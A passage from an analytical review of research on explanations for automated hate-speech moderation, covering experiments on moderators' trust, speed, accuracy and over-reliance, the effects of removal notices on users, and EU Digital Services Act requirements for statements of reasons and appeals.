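The last problem is the choice of participants. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. Unlike moderators, crowd workers don't know a platform's rules well or work through a queue for months. It is hard to say which way this biases the results. Moderators' experience should help them catch errors, but time pressure and long familiarity with a usually reliable system could make them more likely to accept its decisions. Most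 studies also cover only one short session, so they can't show whether reliance grows or fades over time.

### Valuing an explanation by the decisions it could improve

If explanations raise accuracy by one point in an experiment, that could be most of the gain any explanation could have achieved, or almost none of it. Guo and colleagues propose using decision theory to tell which. They define the task by the possible actions (remove the post or leave it), the facts that matter (whether it breaks the rules), how often each fact holds, and a score for each combination of action and fact. They compare people with an ideal decision-maker who knows how all the available information relates to the facts and always takes the action with the best expected score.

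This gives three values:

theoretic value = ideal score with the posts − ideal score without any information

human-complementary value = ideal score with the posts − ideal score knowing only what people decided without explanations

behavioural value = people's score with explanations − people's score without them

In the invented case, half of the posts break the rules, and each right decision scores 1 and each wrong one 0. The ideal decision-maker scores 0.50 without reading anything. Suppose the best possible reading of the posts would score 0.95, because a few depend on context that nobody has. The theoretic value is the difference, 0.45. With advice but no explanations, the moderator scores 0.84. If the moderator's errors are spread evenly over both kinds of post, the ideal decision-maker would also score 0.84 using the moderator's decisions alone, so the human-complementary value is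 0.11. The explanations had a behavioural value of 0.01, about a tenth of that 0.11.

Guo and colleagues also prove that an ideal decision-maker gains nothing from an explanation. The explanation method computes it from the post and the classifier's decision, so it adds no new information. Explanations can help only because people don't use all the information they already have. Because explanations add no information, the theoretic value is the same for every explanation method. It shows whether a task leaves room for improvement, which a researcher can check with a small pilot before building any explanations. To compare methods, Guo and colleagues calculate how well the ideal decision-maker would do after seeing only the explanation.

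Tests of the approach used old experiments. In one on judging the sentiment of product reviews, the calculation showed that most of the explanations could add almost nothing to what people already knew, and the measured effects ranged from −0.02 to 0.01. These results fit the theory, but they were public before anyone made the calculation, so it wasn't a real prediction.

The ideal score is hard to estimate for hate speech. If every post is unique, the ideal decision-maker can memorise the answers and score perfectly, so Guo and colleagues group similar posts. The grouping can lose details such as the "us" in "Us vermin are staying home tonight", which may make the estimated ideal score too low.

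The approach also doesn't measure faithfulness. Guo and colleagues consider faithfulness neither necessary nor sufficient for helping people, which is defensible if the only goal is better decisions on posts. An auditor must instead decide whether the classifier is fit for use. Guo and colleagues tried a task of this kind, in which the decision-maker used explanations to judge whether a model had been trained on toxic comments. Explanations raised accuracy by at most 0.04, but the decision-maker was a language model standing in for people.

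## What experiments with people doing moderation found

Papenmeier and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether faithful explanations earn more trust than unfaithful ones. In 2019 they recruited 327 people, 286 of whom gave usable answers, to act as the administrator of a company's social media pages and label tweets as offensive or not. The researchers used only tweets that all the original annotators had labeled the same way, so most of the right answers were probably clear.

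Nine groups of about 32 people took part. Each group worked with one of three classifiers, whose accuracies were 0.97, 0.76 and 0.03, and saw faithful highlights, random highlights or none. The faithful highlights had very high label agreement, meaning that the four highlighted words alone produced the same label as the full tweet in at least 97% of cases.

In the table, trust is the average questionnaire score, and error adoption is the rate at which people switched from a correct label to the classifier's wrong one.

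| Classifier accuracy | Measure | Faithful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | Trust | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 0.97 | Error adoption | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 0.76 | Trust | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.76 | Error adoption | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 0.03 | Trust | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.03 | Error adoption | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

### Reported trust

Trust depended mostly on the classifier's accuracy. Without highlights, trust fell from 3.0 for the best classifier to 2.0 for the worst. Adding highlights never raised trust and lowered it by at most 0.4.

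With the accurate classifier, either kind of highlight lowered trust by 0.3. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people expect a machine to reason as they do, and that the highlighted words disappointed them. The drop is uncertain, because a rough calculation from the rounded scores gives a p-value of about 0.01, above the stricter threshold of about 0.006 that the researchers had set because they were making many comparisons.

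With the 76% classifier, random highlights lowered trust from 2.6 to 2.2, while faithful ones left it unchanged. People who saw random highlights also felt that they understood the classifier less (2.9, against 3.7 without highlights). Their trust could have dropped because they sensed that the explanation was false, or only because the highlighted words made no sense to them. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because no group saw highlights that looked sensible but were unfaithful.

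Expert readers gave lower ratings to a system that explains its labels after they had read examples of written explanations. Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues (2024), in *Is Explanation All You Need?*, asked 15 AI researchers how useful and trustworthy they would find such a system, compared with one that only gives labels. The participants then had an hour to rate explanations for a sample of 70 texts, drawn from HateXplain and a dataset of implicit hate, before answering the same questions again. Usefulness ratings fell by 47.78% and trustworthiness ratings by 64.32%.

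It is believable that trust fell. Over half of the participants had expected explanations to be "highly useful", but after the session the most common answer was "moderately unuseful". The reported fall of 64% is harder to accept. Most people's trust ratings were 3 or 4 out of 5 before the session. A 64% fall from 4 would leave an average of 1.4, which is only possible if more than half of the participants gave the lowest rating. The paper puts that share at above 30%, so it may have calculated the fall on a different scale.

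The study also had no comparison group, so some of the fall may have come from spending an hour with hateful posts. The explanations came from fairly small open models, such as FLAN-T5 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which were well behind the best models even in 2024. Current models would probably get better ratings.

The participants' preferences about explanations are less likely to have changed. Eleven of the 15 experts wanted explanations that agree with human reasoning (plausibility), and three wanted explanations that agree with the model's reasoning (faithfulness). A platform that followed the majority's preference could produce convincing explanations that are untrue of the classifier, which Jacovi and Goldberg warned about. Matching human reasoning is also difficult, because the participants rejected 39% of the reference explanations, which the researchers had built from human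 annotations.

### Speed

Moderators work through long queues, so an explanation that saves a second or two per post could be worth having even if it never improves a decision. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, tested this with 25 professional moderators at Snapchat. Each moderator judged 2,400 posts, 800 in each of three settings:

- the post alone
- the post with a generic explanation, which was the text of the rule it supposedly broke
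- the post with a structured explanation, which tagged the relevant words and their role in the violation

In the vermin post, a structured explanation might tag "those people" as the target and "are vermin" as a dehumanising comparison.

Structured explanations saved moderators 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the average of 18.14 seconds, which would come to about 35 minutes in an eight-hour shift. Generic explanations had no measurable effect on speed, and most moderators said they looked at them only when in doubt. Of the 25 moderators, 15 said they used the structured explanations consistently, and 21 preferred them.

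The effect on speed varied widely between moderators. Structured explanations made nine of them significantly faster and three significantly slower, and the other 13 showed no clear change. All three who slowed down had started the experiment with structured explanations, when the posts were still unfamiliar, so the explanations may not have caused the slowdown.

The explanations were also better than any system could have produced at the time. They came from human annotations, which the researchers improved by hand, and 80% of the posts had a correct one. The best published model for this task had an F1 of 53%. The researchers used human explanations to find out how much good ones could help, so the 7.4% is closer to an upper limit than to what a platform could have expected in 2024.

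Another experiment found that highlights can reduce the time that the classifier's advice adds. In *Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) had 480 crowd workers judge 48 Wikipedia comments each. The workers predicted whether a small minority, a minority, a majority or a large majority of 54 other people had called each comment toxic.

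The full highlights came from the network that the same researchers built in 2018 to find every attack in a comment. One variant showed only the strongest passage, and another showed keywords chosen by a separate, much simpler classifier. Each row of the table shows the average for 80 people.

| What people saw with the comment | Seconds per comment | Accuracy | Agreement with classifier | Toxic comments missed | False alarms |
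|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.16 | 0.544 | 0.432 | 0.276 | 0.179 |
| Full highlights only | 9.75 | 0.514 | 0.436 | 0.353 | 0.133 |
| Prediction only | 11.87 | 0.525 | 0.535 | 0.315 | 0.160 |
| Prediction and full highlights | 9.95 | 0.524 | 0.533 | 0.337 | 0.139 |
| Prediction and strongest passage | 10.65 | 0.526 | 0.519 | 0.357 | 0.116 |
| Prediction and keywords | 9.88 | 0.518 | 0.531 | 0.346 | 0.135 |

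People took 1.7 seconds longer per comment when they saw the classifier's prediction, presumably because they had to reconcile it with their own view. Adding full highlights to the prediction made them 1.9 seconds faster, so people with both were about as fast as people with no help. Highlights are therefore worth adding for speed only if a platform already shows its moderators a prediction.

Written explanations can slow people down. In *BIASX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) gave 454 crowd workers 30 posts each. The median time per post rose from 10.6 seconds without explanations to about 15 seconds with explanations of the prejudice a post implies. The researchers consider some delay acceptable because they want people to think harder about subtle prejudice.

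Participants who saw only the name of the targeted group, a word or two, also took about four seconds longer, so reading time cannot fully explain the delay. Of these participants, 56% found the task mentally demanding, compared with 41% of those who saw full explanations. People who see only the name may have to work out for themselves how the post attacks that group.

Only the written explanations slowed people down, perhaps because they gave people something else to consider. The highlights and structured tags were inside the post, where the moderator was already looking. But the experiments also used different posts and different tasks, and one used professionals, so the reason for the slowdown is uncertain.

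### Accuracy

Carton and colleagues chose many comments that their classifier got wrong, so that people could not become more accurate just by following it more often. The classifier categorized 37.5% of the comments correctly, while people without help categorized 54.4% correctly. Highlights could therefore make people more accurate only by helping them tell correct predictions from wrong ones.

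Adding full highlights to the prediction did not improve accuracy, which was 0.525 with the prediction alone and 0.524 with the highlights. Neither variant did significantly better. The researchers suggest that the hard part of the task was judging how other people would take the words, which highlighting them does not help with. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in accuracy, so it could easily have missed a gain of one or two percentage points.

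Highlights did change the kinds of mistakes people made. Without help, people missed 28% of toxic comments and wrongly flagged 18% of harmless ones. With highlights but no prediction, they missed 35% and wrongly flagged 13%, probably because they concentrated on the highlighted words and read the rest less carefully. When people also saw predictions, highlights made them less willing to accept that a comment was toxic and more willing to accept that it was harmless. The classifier usually highlighted nothing in comments it classified as harmless, so people seem to have taken a lack of highlights as a sign that a comment was harmless.

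This matters for posts such as "Us vermin" or "verm1n", where a classifier may miss or misread the decisive word. A moderator who relies on highlights would see no sign that anything was wrong. A platform that worries more about missed abuse than about wrongful removals might do better without highlights.

Zhang and colleagues got better results with written explanations, at least when experts wrote them. Of their 30 posts, ten were easy to judge, ten were subtly toxic, and ten looked toxic but were harmless. People saw either no explanation, just the name of the targeted group, an expert explanation written by the researchers, or one written by GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022. The expert explanations raised people's accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on the subtly toxic posts, by 7.7 on the harmless posts that looked toxic, and by 4.7 overall.

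| Posts | GPT-3.5 explanations that were correct | People correct with GPT-3.5 explanations | People correct with expert explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtly toxic | 60% | 56.4% | 64.1% |
| Deceptively harmless | 90% | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| Easy | 100% | 98.0% | 97.0% |

The paper reports a gain of 2.4 points from GPT-3.5's explanations on the subtly toxic posts, which does not fit its other figures. If 64.1% was a gain of 7.2 points, people without explanations were right 56.9% of the time, so the 56.4% with GPT-3.5 would be a loss of half a point. Either way, the effect on these posts was small.

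The experiment also cannot show how much of the gain from expert explanations came from the reasons they gave. The experts knew the right answers, and their explanations revealed those answers. For example, "Uses profanity without prejudice or hate" gives a verdict as well as a reason, and no group saw the verdict without the reason. People still got more than a third of the subtly toxic posts wrong when every explanation they saw was correct, so many evidently disagreed with the experts or paid little attention to them.

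Among the professional moderators at Snapchat, neither generic nor structured explanations changed accuracy significantly. Without explanations, individual moderators' accuracy ranged from 73% to 92%. Calabrese and colleagues had not expected an improvement, because professionals already know the policy well. The researchers caution that accuracy was measured against crowd workers' labels, so some of the moderators' errors may have been better judgments than the labels.

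In *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023) compared highlights with counterfactual explanations, which show a slightly edited post that the classifier would no longer flag. For the vermin post, a counterfactual might replace "vermin" with "guests". The 283 participants judged 12 tweets that a classifier had flagged, half of them wrongly, as anti-Asian hate. The paper reports that participants were significantly more accurate with highlights than with counterfactuals, by about a third of a standard deviation.

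The printed averages do not support this. They are 0.476 and 0.465, with standard deviations slightly above 0.10, so they differ by about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is far from significant. One of the averages may be a misprint. Both are below the 0.50 that anyone could have scored by calling every tweet hateful. The researchers had picked the flagged tweets that the classifier was least confident about, so many of the labels were probably debatable.

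### Over-reliance

The most worrying result in these experiments is the error adoption rate for Papenmeier's accurate classifier. People who saw faithful highlights replaced a correct label with the classifier's wrong one in 36% of cases, compared with 6% for people who saw no highlights. Yet the people who saw faithful highlights reported slightly less trust in the classifier. A platform that relied on faithfulness scores and trust questionnaires would have missed the problem.

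A faithful highlight could easily have this effect. An attentive moderator can use the highlight on "vermin" in the pest-control advertisement to spot the mistake, but a hurried one may see only an offensive word marked as evidence.

The result is also very noisy. Each person had one chance to adopt an error, so 36% is 11 or 12 people and 6% is about two. Faithful highlights probably led people to adopt more errors than no highlights did, but the difference between faithful and random highlights (36% against 17%) could be chance. The tweets came in ten sets, so only about three people in each group judged any particular error, and one or two unusually convincing errors could have made a large difference. Papenmeier and colleagues call the results of this measure ambiguous.

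With the 76% classifier, each person had three or four chances to adopt an error, so the measurement is more reliable. The rates were 12%, 13% and 11%. If faithful highlights generally made errors more convincing, the effect should have appeared here too. It may occur only with very accurate classifiers, whose users have little reason to stay alert. That would be a problem for platforms with good classifiers, but testing it would require repeating the experiment with more errors per person.

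Faithful highlights on the accurate classifier also had a small benefit. People corrected 32% of their own mistakes with them and 26% without them. If these rates are right, the additional corrections would balance the additional error only if someone started with five mistakes on the 14 tweets that the classifier labelled correctly. Most people probably make fewer mistakes than that on tweets with clear labels.

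In Carton and colleagues' experiment, seeing the classifier's prediction caused people to over-rely on it, raising their agreement with the classifier from 0.432 to 0.535. They became more accurate when the classifier was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Highlights did not significantly change this.

Their keyword highlights come close to a condition that Papenmeier's experiment lacked, in which highlights look sensible but aren't faithful to the displayed prediction. A separate classifier chose the keywords, so they could be unfaithful in this way. People who saw them were about as fast, as accurate and as likely to agree with the classifier as people who saw the full highlights. This suggests that people's behaviour doesn't depend much on whether a sensible-looking highlight is faithful. But the evidence is limited because about half of the comments had little or no highlighting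 in any variant, and on the others both methods must often have marked the same words.

Written explanations appear to influence people's judgments more strongly. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 wrongly explained that one toxic post was harmless. Only 39.8% of people who read this explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those without an explanation. For another post, which contained a stereotype about transgender people, GPT-3.5 correctly identified the prejudice, and the share of correct answers rose from 39.7% to 60.2%. In both cases, people's judgments shifted towards the explanation. Two posts are not much evidence, but such opposite effects would explain why the average effect of GPT-3.5's explanations on subtly toxic posts was so small.

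People also didn't seem to notice the difference in quality. Four of GPT-3.5's ten explanations for the subtly toxic posts were wrong. Yet 77.1% of the people who saw GPT-3.5's explanations agreed that the explanations had made them more aware of subtle stereotypes, compared with 78.1% of those who saw the experts'.

Professionals may be harder to mislead. Ten percent of the posts that the Snapchat moderators judged did not break the policy, and explanations did not make the moderators significantly less accurate on these posts. Calabrese and colleagues also attached wrong explanations to another 10% of the posts and again found no significant change. But those posts did break the policy, so a moderator who believed the wrong explanation would still have given the right verdict, and only the posts that did not break the policy could reveal over-reliance. With 80 of these per setting and 25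 moderators, there were still about 2,000 judgments for each kind of explanation, far more than in the experiments with crowd workers.

Earlier work cited by Calabrese and colleagues found that wrong explanations can change crowd workers' minds about whether a post is hateful.

The three experts who rated GPT-4o's explanations for Hu and Lee in January 2026 also judged whether each post was hateful, after seeing the model's verdict and explanation. When the verdict conflicted with the dataset's label, the experts agreed with the model in 74.8% of cases if its explanation had a HateXScore above 0.5, and in 22.7% if the score was lower.

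The experts who sided with the model found its answer convincing, but that answer may still have been wrong, because the only other evidence about the right answer was the disputed label. The explanations may not have been what persuaded them, since nobody judged the same posts without explanations. Posts that openly insult a protected group get high scores most easily, and the experts might have called many of those posts hateful even without an explanation.

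Given GPT-4o's error rates on the three datasets involved, the 600 explanations probably included only about 165 conflicts. Its average scores were above 0.8, so the 22.7% may be based on only a few of these conflicts. A better test would have the experts judge every post before seeing the explanation, then record how often a high-scoring explanation moves them towards the wrong answer on posts whose labels are beyond dispute.

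All the experiments in this section except Hu and Lee's date from 2024 or earlier, and even GPT-4o is no longer a current model. Newer models probably write fewer wrong explanations, but over-reliance may not have declined along with the error rate, because the remaining wrong explanations may be more fluent and moderators who rarely see a mistake may become less careful.

### Discomfort, and who bears it

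Some moderators belong to the groups attacked in the hateful posts they read all day, so Nguyen and colleagues recruited roughly equal numbers of Asian and non-Asian participants to judge the tweets about Asian people. To measure discomfort, they asked participants to rate six negative feelings, such as sadness and anger, from 1 to 5 before and after the task, then calculated the rise in the total.

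Discomfort rose by 3.4 points without explanations and by 1.7 points with highlights. The researchers suggest that highlights let people look at a few words without taking in the full hostility of a sentence. If so, highlights may also lead people to miss toxic posts, since skimming the rest of a post is a likely reason why people in Carton and colleagues' experiment missed more toxic comments.

With counterfactuals, discomfort rose by 4.1 points among Asian participants and by 1.7 among the others. This gap did not appear clearly with highlights or without explanations. Asian participants were also faster, averaging 257 seconds for the 12 tweets compared with 349 for the others. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this gives platforms using counterfactuals a financial incentive to send hateful posts to moderators from the group under attack, who would finish sooner but suffer more.

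They also report that counterfactuals increased agreement with prejudiced statements about Asians. One possible reason is that an edited tweet can still be insulting, and readers may infer that the remaining insult is acceptable if the classifier no longer flags it. However, the measure is questionable. Two of its three statements are about the Chinese Communist Party, such as the claim that it uses cameras to spy on innocent people, which someone can believe without being prejudiced against Asians. The measure also counted only increases in agreement, so small random changes between people's first and second answers would raise the average.

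None of these findings is secure. With five measures, three conditions and two groups of participants, the researchers could make at least 30 comparisons, and one or two would be expected to look significant by chance. The significant p-values lie between 0.012 and 0.045, and none would survive a standard correction for 30 comparisons. The participants were also crowd workers who read only 12 tweets, while professional moderators may read hundreds of posts in a shift. The difference in discomfort when participants saw counterfactuals is still worth testing with professionals, because an average over all moderators would hide it.

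## What explanations do for people whose posts are moderated

Moderators see many decisions and can learn how often a classifier gets them wrong. A person whose post is removed sees one decision, doesn't know the error rate, and has something to lose, such as an argument, a joke or an account that brings in money. That person also knows what the post was meant to say, which a moderator has to guess. People can accept the removal or appeal, and some rewrite the post and try again.

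The reliance ratios that suit moderators don't work for someone who sees only one decision. A better test of a notice is whether people appeal when their posts were wrongly removed and don't when the removal was correct. Suppose, with invented figures, that a platform removes 100 posts, 20 of them wrongly. If the notices give no reason, 10 of the 20 wronged authors appeal, and so do 16 of the other 80. If the notices give a reason, 15 of the 20 appeal and 8 of the 80. Total appeals fall only from 26 to 23, but the share that should succeed rises from 38% to 65%. None of the studies below measured this. Most of them recorded what people did after a removal, or how fair, trustworthy or legitimate they found the process.

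### What people do after an explained removal

Most of the evidence comes from Reddit, where volunteers moderate each community, or subreddit. Some moderators give a reason for a removal and others remove posts silently, so researchers can compare the two.

Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, analysed 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who received an explanation for a removal had lower odds of later removals. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots.

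In a companion survey, *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) questioned 907 Reddit users a few hours after their posts were removed. Of these, 37% did not understand why their post was removed, 29% expressed frustration, and only 18% accepted the removal as appropriate. People who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to want to post again. Both results are correlations, and subreddits that explain removals may also have clearer rules or more patient moderators.

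Newer research has found similar results. *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026) describes Shan and Qiu's study of about 10,000 users in 40 subreddits. After a removal, people broke fewer rules and received more upvotes, and both effects were stronger when moderators had explained the removal. Explanations may also affect people who only read them. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023), which covers 85.5 million posts in two large subreddits, reports that people posted more after seeing explanations of other users' removals.

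The largest study, *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026), followed 9.3 million Reddit users after 11.8 million removal notices sent between 2021 and 2025. It estimated each user's probability of *self-censorship*, which reaches 0.5 when their posting falls by about 84%, and of *resistance*, which is high when moderators keep removing their posts at an unusual rate. Users who show neither count as compliant.

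Notices from bots did better on these measures than notices from people. After a bot's notice, compliance was 0.078 higher on average than after a notice from a shared moderator-team account, and 0.045 higher than after one from a moderator's personal account. Self-censorship was 0.085 and 0.072 lower, respectively. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take a bot's notice as routine enforcement rather than a personal judgement.

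Another possible reason is that bots and people send notices about different things, as a calculation from the published counts shows. Account problems here mean the account is new, unverified or short of karma, Reddit's score for votes received.

| Sender | Notices | About account problems | About harmful or illegal content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 10.2 million | 55% | 0.5% |
| Moderator-team account | 0.6 million | 18% | 7.0% |
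| Personal account | 1.1 million | 15% | 3.8% |

Users can more easily accept that their account is too new than that their post is hateful. This difference can't fully explain the bots' advantage, which appeared within every category and was larger for harmful content. But the categories are broad, and human moderators may handle the worst cases in each. The result is also weak evidence about classifiers, since nearly three quarters of the bot notices concerned account problems or formatting, which a fixed rule can check.

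The wording of the notices was also correlated with resistance. Longer messages were associated with more resistance, with a slope of 0.90 for harmful content but only 0.19 for account problems. Messages that gave causal reasons were associated with less resistance. These correlations may not reflect an effect of the wording. For example, moderators may write longer messages to people with worse records, which would produce the same pattern even if length had no effect.

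### Whether people accept the process

Users can't see how an automated system reaches its decisions, and they easily associate it with censorship. Because of this, Brunk, Mattern and Riehle studied how transparency, trust and acceptance are related in comment moderation (*Effect of Transparency and Trust on Acceptance of Automatic Online Comment Moderation*, 2019).

Molina and Sundar (2022), in *When AI moderates online content*, tested whether people trust such a system more if they can contribute to it. They assigned 676 participants to 18 conditions, or about 38 people each. The conditions varied three things:

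- who moderated (an AI, a human or both)
- how open the process was (not at all, transparent, or transparent with a chance to give input)
- whether the system flagged the content, which concerned hate speech or suicidal thoughts

Overall, people trusted the AI as much as the human. They trusted it more if they thought machines were accurate and objective, and less if they thought machines couldn't judge nuance. In one version, participants could add their own terms to the list of words the AI had selected. Penn State's *Users trust AI as much as humans for flagging problematic content* reports that those who did so trusted the AI as much as a human editor.

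Molina and Sundar attribute the effect of giving input to a greater sense of agency. If that is right, a feedback box might raise trust even if the platform ignored what people typed into it. That trust would be unwarranted, as *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* defines the term. The participants were also evaluating how a system classified content in an experiment, rather than reacting to the removal of their own posts.

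People's opinion of the outcome may matter more than anything a platform does about the process. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) is based on 93 valid responses from US Facebook users. Each participant saw four decisions about real Facebook posts, chosen mainly because people disagreed about them. The researchers randomly varied who was said to have made each decision (paid contractors, an algorithm, an expert panel or a jury of users) and whether the post stayed up. Participants answered five questions about each decision, such as whether the process was fair, for a total score between 5 and 25.

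Expert panels scored 1.81 points higher than algorithms and 1.68 higher than juries. Algorithms and contractors did not differ reliably. Each step of agreement with the outcome added 1.87 points, about as much as replacing an algorithm with experts. If agreement was measured on a five-point scale, like the other questions, scores would differ by about 7.5 points between full disagreement and full agreement.

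About half of participants (51%) picked the algorithm as the most impartial of the four processes, but 34% picked it as the least trustworthy.

Pan and colleagues chose to study bystanders, and the outcome probably has an even stronger effect on people whose own posts are removed. Satisfaction surveys are therefore a poor test of notices. An accurate, clear notice about a justified removal will still annoy many recipients, and a platform could improve its ratings by removing fewer posts.

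### Help for people who report posts

Ordinary users also have to judge posts when they report them. Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets anyone notify a platform of illegal content, but the notice must include a substantiated reason. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model can help with this. They asked 450 people in Germany to go through a feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal under German law, and choose the provision that each illegal post broke.

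One group had no AI help, another saw a single suggested provision with a short justification, and a third saw arguments for and against several provisions. For each person who had help, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

| | Single suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
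| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

When the AI was wrong, people did much better with arguments on both sides, even though the wrong provision came with the stronger arguments. When the AI was right, the difference was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance. Wrong suggestions did the most harm when they were close to the right answer, which fits the earlier finding that plausible errors are hard to notice.

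Neither kind of help improved the reasons people wrote. The results show no reliable difference between any of the groups, although the abstract says a single suggestion "can degrade" those reasons. Seeing arguments on both sides did not make people more restrained either. When the AI suggested an overly broad provision, 91.7% of people who saw both sides chose a severe measure such as removal, compared with 81.5% of those who saw a single suggestion, but this difference was not significant. The experiment can't show whether AI help leads people to report lawful posts, because the researchers excluded participants who did that.

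A removal notice usually resembles the single suggestion, since it gives one rule and one justification. Adding the best argument against the removal might help users recognise a mistake and decide whether to appeal. Nobody seems to have tested this, and a platform might be reluctant to argue against its own decision.

### What EU law requires

When a platform restricts a post or an account because of illegal content or a breach of its rules, Article 17 of the DSA requires a statement of reasons. It must contain:

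- the measure, such as removal, reduced visibility or suspension, and where relevant its duration and the territory it covers
- the facts and circumstances the platform relied on, including, where relevant, whether it acted on a report
- where applicable, the use of automated means to detect the post or to decide on it
- the law or the platform rule at issue, and why the platform considers that the post breaks it
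- the ways to challenge the decision

The statement must be easy to understand and as precise and specific as reasonably possible in the circumstances. It should enable the user to challenge the decision effectively.

Under Article 20, all but the smallest online platforms must accept complaints about their moderation decisions free of charge for at least six months after the decision. Appropriately qualified staff must supervise the handling of these complaints, and a platform may not decide them solely by automated means. A classifier may still decide the original removal alone.

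A reviewer who sees the classifier's score and highlights first may simply confirm them, as people in the moderation experiments sometimes did. It seems safer for the reviewer to read the post and the author's complaint and reach a provisional verdict before seeing the classifier's output.

### A lawful notice that is untrue of the classifier

Take the post "Those people are vermin, send them home", with its score of 0.92. Suppose that deleting "vermin" lowers the score only to 0.88, while deleting "send them home" lowers it to 0.30. The platform sends this notice:

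> We have permanently removed your post in all countries. An automated system detected it and made the decision. Our policy on hateful conduct forbids comparing people to animals, and your post calls people vermin. You can complain to us free of charge within six months, take the case to an out-of-court dispute body, or go to court.

The notice covers every item on the list, but it gives the wrong reason for the score. The platform must state the facts it "relied on", and it can argue that it relied on the text of the post and its own rule. On that reading, the notice probably complies, since the Article requires a platform to say whether it used automated means, but not how the classifier weighed the words. A strict reader could object that a classifier acting alone relied on "send them home", and that the notice must say so.

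Whether this is a defect depends on what the author wants to do.

It does little harm in an appeal, because the reviewer only has to decide whether the post breaks the rule. The author might reply that "those people" are characters in a film. Authors are also harder than moderators to mislead about their own posts. For example, the false explanation of the complaint about the neighbours could fool a moderator, but not the person who wrote the complaint.

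The same notice misleads an author who wants to rewrite the post. Replacing "vermin" with "a nuisance" would remove the stated problem, but the classifier would probably flag the new version too. The platform would then have to give a different reason, and the author would reasonably think the rules are arbitrary.

Notices that misstate why a post was flagged also mislead anyone who uses them to look for patterns. If a classifier flags posts for mentioning a particular group, the notices may cite rules on insults, threats or harassment, and an organisation that collected thousands of them would miss the shared cause. Finding that cause requires faithfulness tests, which need access to the classifier.

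A notice doesn't have to describe the classifier's reasoning faithfully to be useful for an appeal, but nobody should treat it as evidence of how the classifier works. Some statements in it must be true whatever its purpose, above all any statement about whether a person reviewed the post. Users who wrongly believe that someone has already reviewed their post may see no point in asking for a review.

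### How notices and appeals work in practice

Many users say they receive no explanation. In June 2026 the Oversight Board agreed with Meta's decision to ban an Instagram account with 70,000 followers for threatening posts about a journalist, but raised concerns about due process. Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* reports that the Board received more than 750 public comments. Many commenters wrote that they could not appeal or never learned why they had lost their accounts. Many also believed that automated systems had made the decisions, even on appeal.

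People who lost an account are more likely to comment than people who didn't, so these comments can't show how common the problem is. Their allegations would be serious in the EU, where Articles 17 and 20 also cover account suspensions.

The Board suggested that Meta let users explain themselves in writing when they appeal, and tell them when AI has penalised their account. Because the case was a pilot, these were not formal recommendations. Telling users about the use of AI would bring what Meta discloses outside the EU closer to what EU law already requires, but users still wouldn't know how the AI decided.

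On 1 October 2026 the Board announced research on principles for using language models in moderation, but it has not yet published the principles. The research will draw on confidential early access to Meta's new system. The Board has also asked the public how platforms should route cases to human reviewers and inform users about decisions and appeals. The Board's answer could matter a great deal for written explanations, since language models can produce a different one for every post at little cost.

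The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argued in 2020 that automated moderation must be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal. York and McSherry (2026) accept in the title of *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* that it is no longer temporary, which makes transparency and easy appeals more important. Their second post, *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay—Accountability Must Keep Pace*, opens with errors by Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content, revealed in documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen.

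Even a good explanation is of limited use if nobody outside the platform can check it. Under Article 21 of the DSA, users can take a dispute to an independent body. The platform must engage with that body in good faith but isn't bound by its decisions. In *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (2026), Hughes, the chief executive of one such body, Appeals Centre Europe, reports that it received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026. Two thirds of the eligible disputes from individual users, a group that Hughes puts at more than 5,000, concerned suspended accounts.

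By the end of March, the centre had reviewed the content in fewer than 150 of the suspension disputes, or less than one in twenty. In most of the others, the platform could not or would not supply the post that led to the suspension. Without the post, a reviewer can't judge whether the stated reason fits it, however precise the reason is. Platforms, regulators and dispute bodies are now working on common standards for this.

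Where the centre did see reported hate speech that platforms had left up, it disagreed with the platform in 70% of cases. People mostly dispute decisions they think are wrong, so this figure isn't the platforms' general error rate. It does show that reporters, like authors, need explanations, because leaving a post up can also be a mistake.

### Whether explanations help evaders

A detailed explanation can help people break the rules without getting caught, which gives platforms a reason to keep their notices vague. If a notice highlights "vermin", the author may disguise the word next time. A faithful highlight helps an evader more than a reference to a rule does, because it shows what the classifier reacts to and not just what the platform forbids. But the same details would help an honest author rewrite a post.

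The Reddit studies don't settle whether this happens. Fewer removals after an explanation may mean that people learned the rules or that they learned to avoid detection. Zhou and colleagues point out this ambiguity in earlier research, but their own measure has it too, because someone who keeps posting abuse that moderators no longer catch counts as compliant. Their finding about longer messages doesn't support the objection either, since resistance includes only posts that moderators caught.

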